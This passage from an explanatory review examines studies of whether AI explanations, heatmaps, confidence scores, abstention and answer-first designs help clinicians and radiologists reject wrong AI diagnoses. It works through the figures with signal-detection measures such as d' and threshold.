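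Highlighting has also added little when the AI was more accurate. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image areas that had influenced it. The additional gain from the map was not significant. Because these figures measure overall accuracy, the map could have led the surgeons to reject fewer correct predictions but accept more wrong ones.

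### Step-by-step reasoning

Written explanations can give a clinician more to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from the language model GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

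| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% | 1.4–2.0 |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% | 1.8–2.1 |

*(The ranges arise because the study reports separate rates for cases with correct and incorrect explanations. d' is arithmetic on those rates. For the list, the rates refer to the first diagnosis.)*

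Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning diagnosed 12.2 percentage points more cases correctly than those without AI, and 7.2 points more than those who saw only the model's diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow the model. The table is consistent with this, but nearly all of the 7.2-point advantage comes from rejecting correct advice less often. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis.

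However, the groups received different advice, because asking GPT-4 for a different format changed some of its answers. It was wrong on five cases with the plain diagnosis, four with the reasoning and seven with the list. The rates for wrong advice are therefore each based on a few cases, some of which may have been more misleading than others.

Spitzer and colleagues also separately analysed the cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were either right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, the reasoning had no significant effect. Accuracy was 89.6% with the plain diagnosis, 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list, which had looked by far the worst before. These high figures suggest that the model was right in nearly all of these cases, so the analysis is fairer but provides little evidence about how radiologists respond to wrong advice.

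Radiologists followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the AI's reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time when it was not. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, errors in it should have made them more sceptical. It was fortunate that they were not, since the diagnoses were right. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) points out that an explanation can contain a lot of incorrect information when the AI's prediction is correct, and can be largely correct when the prediction is wrong. A flawed explanation is therefore evidence of a wrong diagnosis only to the extent that the two tend to occur together.

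### When a confidence score helps

A confidence score has the same limitation. The radiologist in the earlier example makes 10 errors in 100 films if she always sides with her AI, with 8 in their 26 disagreements and 2 on films where both are wrong. Suppose the AI now marks each label as high or low confidence, and she relies on her own reading whenever its confidence is low.

| | Low confidence on the 8 wrong labels | Low confidence on the 18 correct labels | Her total errors |
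|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence when wrong | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Unrelated to correctness | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| Higher confidence when wrong | 2 | 9 | 17 |

In the first row, she accepts 15 of the 18 correct labels and 2 of the 8 wrong ones, so her d' from the score alone is about 1.6. In the second row, her d' from the score is zero, and she would do better to ignore the score.

Developers often check whether an AI's confidence matches its accuracy on average, which is called calibration. A calibrated score can still be useless for detecting which labels are wrong. If an AI is right nine times in ten and attaches "90% confident" to every label, its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but a radiologist learns only the overall error rate. To detect the errors, she also needs the score to be lower on the wrong labels.

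People respond to confidence scores even when the scores don't meet that condition. In the chest X-ray experiment with boxes, the researchers chose each confidence figure at random between 65% and 94%, so it carried no information about whether the advice was right. The figure still affected how physicians used correct advice. Non-radiologists did better with boxes than with typical examples only when the stated confidence was high, while radiologists did so only when it was low.

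Lay participants behave similarly. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims, and balanced high and low certainty across right and wrong verdicts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with the same design, people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was right, but the AI's stated certainty affected their confidence more.

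Even an informative score misses some errors. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a small study in which medical experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses despite seeing an uncertainty score. An explanation of the uncertainty then lowered their confidence in wrong predictions that the model had marked as uncertain. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions not marked as uncertain, and some experts became more confident because the sources of uncertainty in the explanation matched their own.

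#### An AI that declines to answer

A system can also withhold an output when it is unsure, but language models seldom do so when they should. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested this by removing important information from medical questions and giving a model the option of not answering. The model declined only 13% of the questions that human reviewers thought it should decline. When it did decline, the reviewers agreed 71% of the time.

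Withholding outputs also changes what clinicians do. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI withheld some predictions and notified clinicians when it did. This partly offset the harm inaccurate AI did to their treatment decisions. It also raised false negatives, so clinicians undertreated patients compared with their decisions without AI. They seem to have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not need the treatment. Clinicians who had used AI before did not show this negative effect.

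### Changes of mind in both directions

Few clinical experiments report what happens to both kinds of error when advice comes with a confidence score. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) does so for 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each participant examined X-rays of the arm or hand from three patients and said whether there was any abnormality. They then saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had used, followed by the AI's yes-or-no answer with a percentage confidence. The AI was correct on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

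There were only two possible answers, so accuracy converts directly into agreement with the AI. The first figure in each pair is how often participants' answers matched the AI's before they saw any of its output.

| | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 44% → 57% | 41% → 51% | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.2 → −0.1 |
| Qualified radiographers | 51% → 65% | 31% → 36% | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.2 → 0.0 |

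*(Arithmetic from the published accuracies.)*

Both groups moved towards the AI whether it was right or wrong. Students shifted by 13 percentage points when it was right and 10 when it was wrong, so their threshold fell and their discrimination hardly changed. The qualified radiographers shifted by 15 and 4 points, which suggests some improvement in discrimination. But they made only 39 final decisions on examinations where the AI was wrong, and the margin of error on their final d' is about ±0.5.

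Some of the improvement may not have come from the AI. Participants first answered about single images, then gave their final answers about the whole examination after seeing every view. The study had no group without AI to show how much the extra views helped. Many participants also read the X-rays on their phones, which may explain why their unaided accuracy was so low.

The heatmap alone did not improve accuracy. When the AI was right, participants' overall accuracy stayed at 49.2% after they saw the heatmap, and when the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 58.8%. The fall was statistically significant on examinations with an abnormality. A heatmap without a diagnosis shows which areas the AI relied on but not what it diagnosed, so a participant could easily take a highlighted area as a sign of disease, or the lack of highlighting on a fracture as a sign that nothing was wrong.

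The confidence percentage was not a dependable guide either. In the four examinations that Rainey and colleagues illustrate, the AI was right with 83.6% and 97.0% confidence and wrong with 65.2% and 99.3%. A radiographer who trusted the 99.3% answer would have missed an abnormality. Every participant saw the percentage, so the study cannot show how they would have responded to the same answers without it.

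### Evidence without a recommendation

An AI can also show evidence and leave the conclusion to the user. In their experiment on finding themes among words, Benk and Miller compared this arrangement with no AI, a plain recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives. The recommendations were right 70% of the time.

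The five groups were about equally accurate. The drop in threshold (c) that came with a recommendation was largest, at 0.34, when the recommendation included an explanation. People who could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation had nearly the same threshold as those without AI. Participants who knew more about the subject had a higher d', but their threshold was no different.

A threshold can move by this much without changing overall accuracy. Suppose a radiologist with a d' of 1.5 reads 100 scans with a tumour and 100 without. If her threshold for reporting a tumour is 0.17, she misses 28 tumours and raises 18 false alarms. If it falls to −0.17, she misses 18 and raises 28 false alarms, so her total is still 46 errors.

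The explanations and exploration tools gave participants information about the puzzle in front of them, so the lack of a significant difference in d' also counts against the simple prediction.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Some designs make a clinician commit to her own answer before she sees the AI's, which forces her to think about the case. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites the same work but adds that the measures made the system harder to use.

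As with warnings, people could accept fewer wrong recommendations simply because they have become less willing to accept any, and the indirect evidence mostly suggests this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, and then its explanation. For each extra point of confidence in their first answer, their odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation fell by about 42%. Sticking with a confident answer could be sensible if confident answers were more often right, but it also makes confident mistakes hard to correct. The explanation raised participants' confidence without making them more accurate than the prediction alone had.

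Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic aids that suggests a similar drawback. The aids' suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they came before the doctors had formed a first hypothesis, but did little when they came afterwards. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* also reports that, in controlled studies of AI as a second opinion, people more often relied on it too little than too much. This fits the pooled results of Berger and colleagues, in which people adopted correct advice in only 34% of disagreements.

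Discrimination could still improve, because a doctor who has already worked through a case knows more about it when she judges the AI's answer. To show such a gain, researchers would have to randomise whether doctors answer before seeing the AI's answer and report how much correct advice they then reject.

### When the extra information improves discrimination

In the more promising results, clinicians could use skills they already had to compare something on the screen with the case itself. A radiologist can look inside a box and see whether there is a fracture, or read that a diagnosis rests on a swollen lymph node and check the scan for one. The endoscopists in Reverberi and colleagues' study saw the AI's label flicker or disappear, and the AI was wrong more often on the growths where its output seemed uncertain. The region box in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment also showed radiologists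 where to look.

This kind of check catches only the errors that the explanation exposes. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI that judges how far a cancer has spread, one type of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions. This helped them find errors about the lesions, but not errors in how the AI derived the cancer's stage from them. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with biased models faced a similar problem, because they had to infer a fault in the model's reasoning from a mark on an image.

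Explanations that cite specific evidence seem more useful than general ones. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports that explanations citing particular evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12% in a question-answering task. Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment named the underlying documents as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, and turned back to them when the explanation seemed flawed. A fluent explanation of a wrong answer can therefore discourage people from checking the documents and finding the error.

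Before any clinician uses the system, a hospital can run the AI on archived cases with known diagnoses and check whether its confidence is lower, or the regions it marks are less plausible, on the cases it gets wrong. These signals can help clinicians decide which outputs to reject only if there is such a difference, and the hospital still has to test whether clinicians notice it and act on it.
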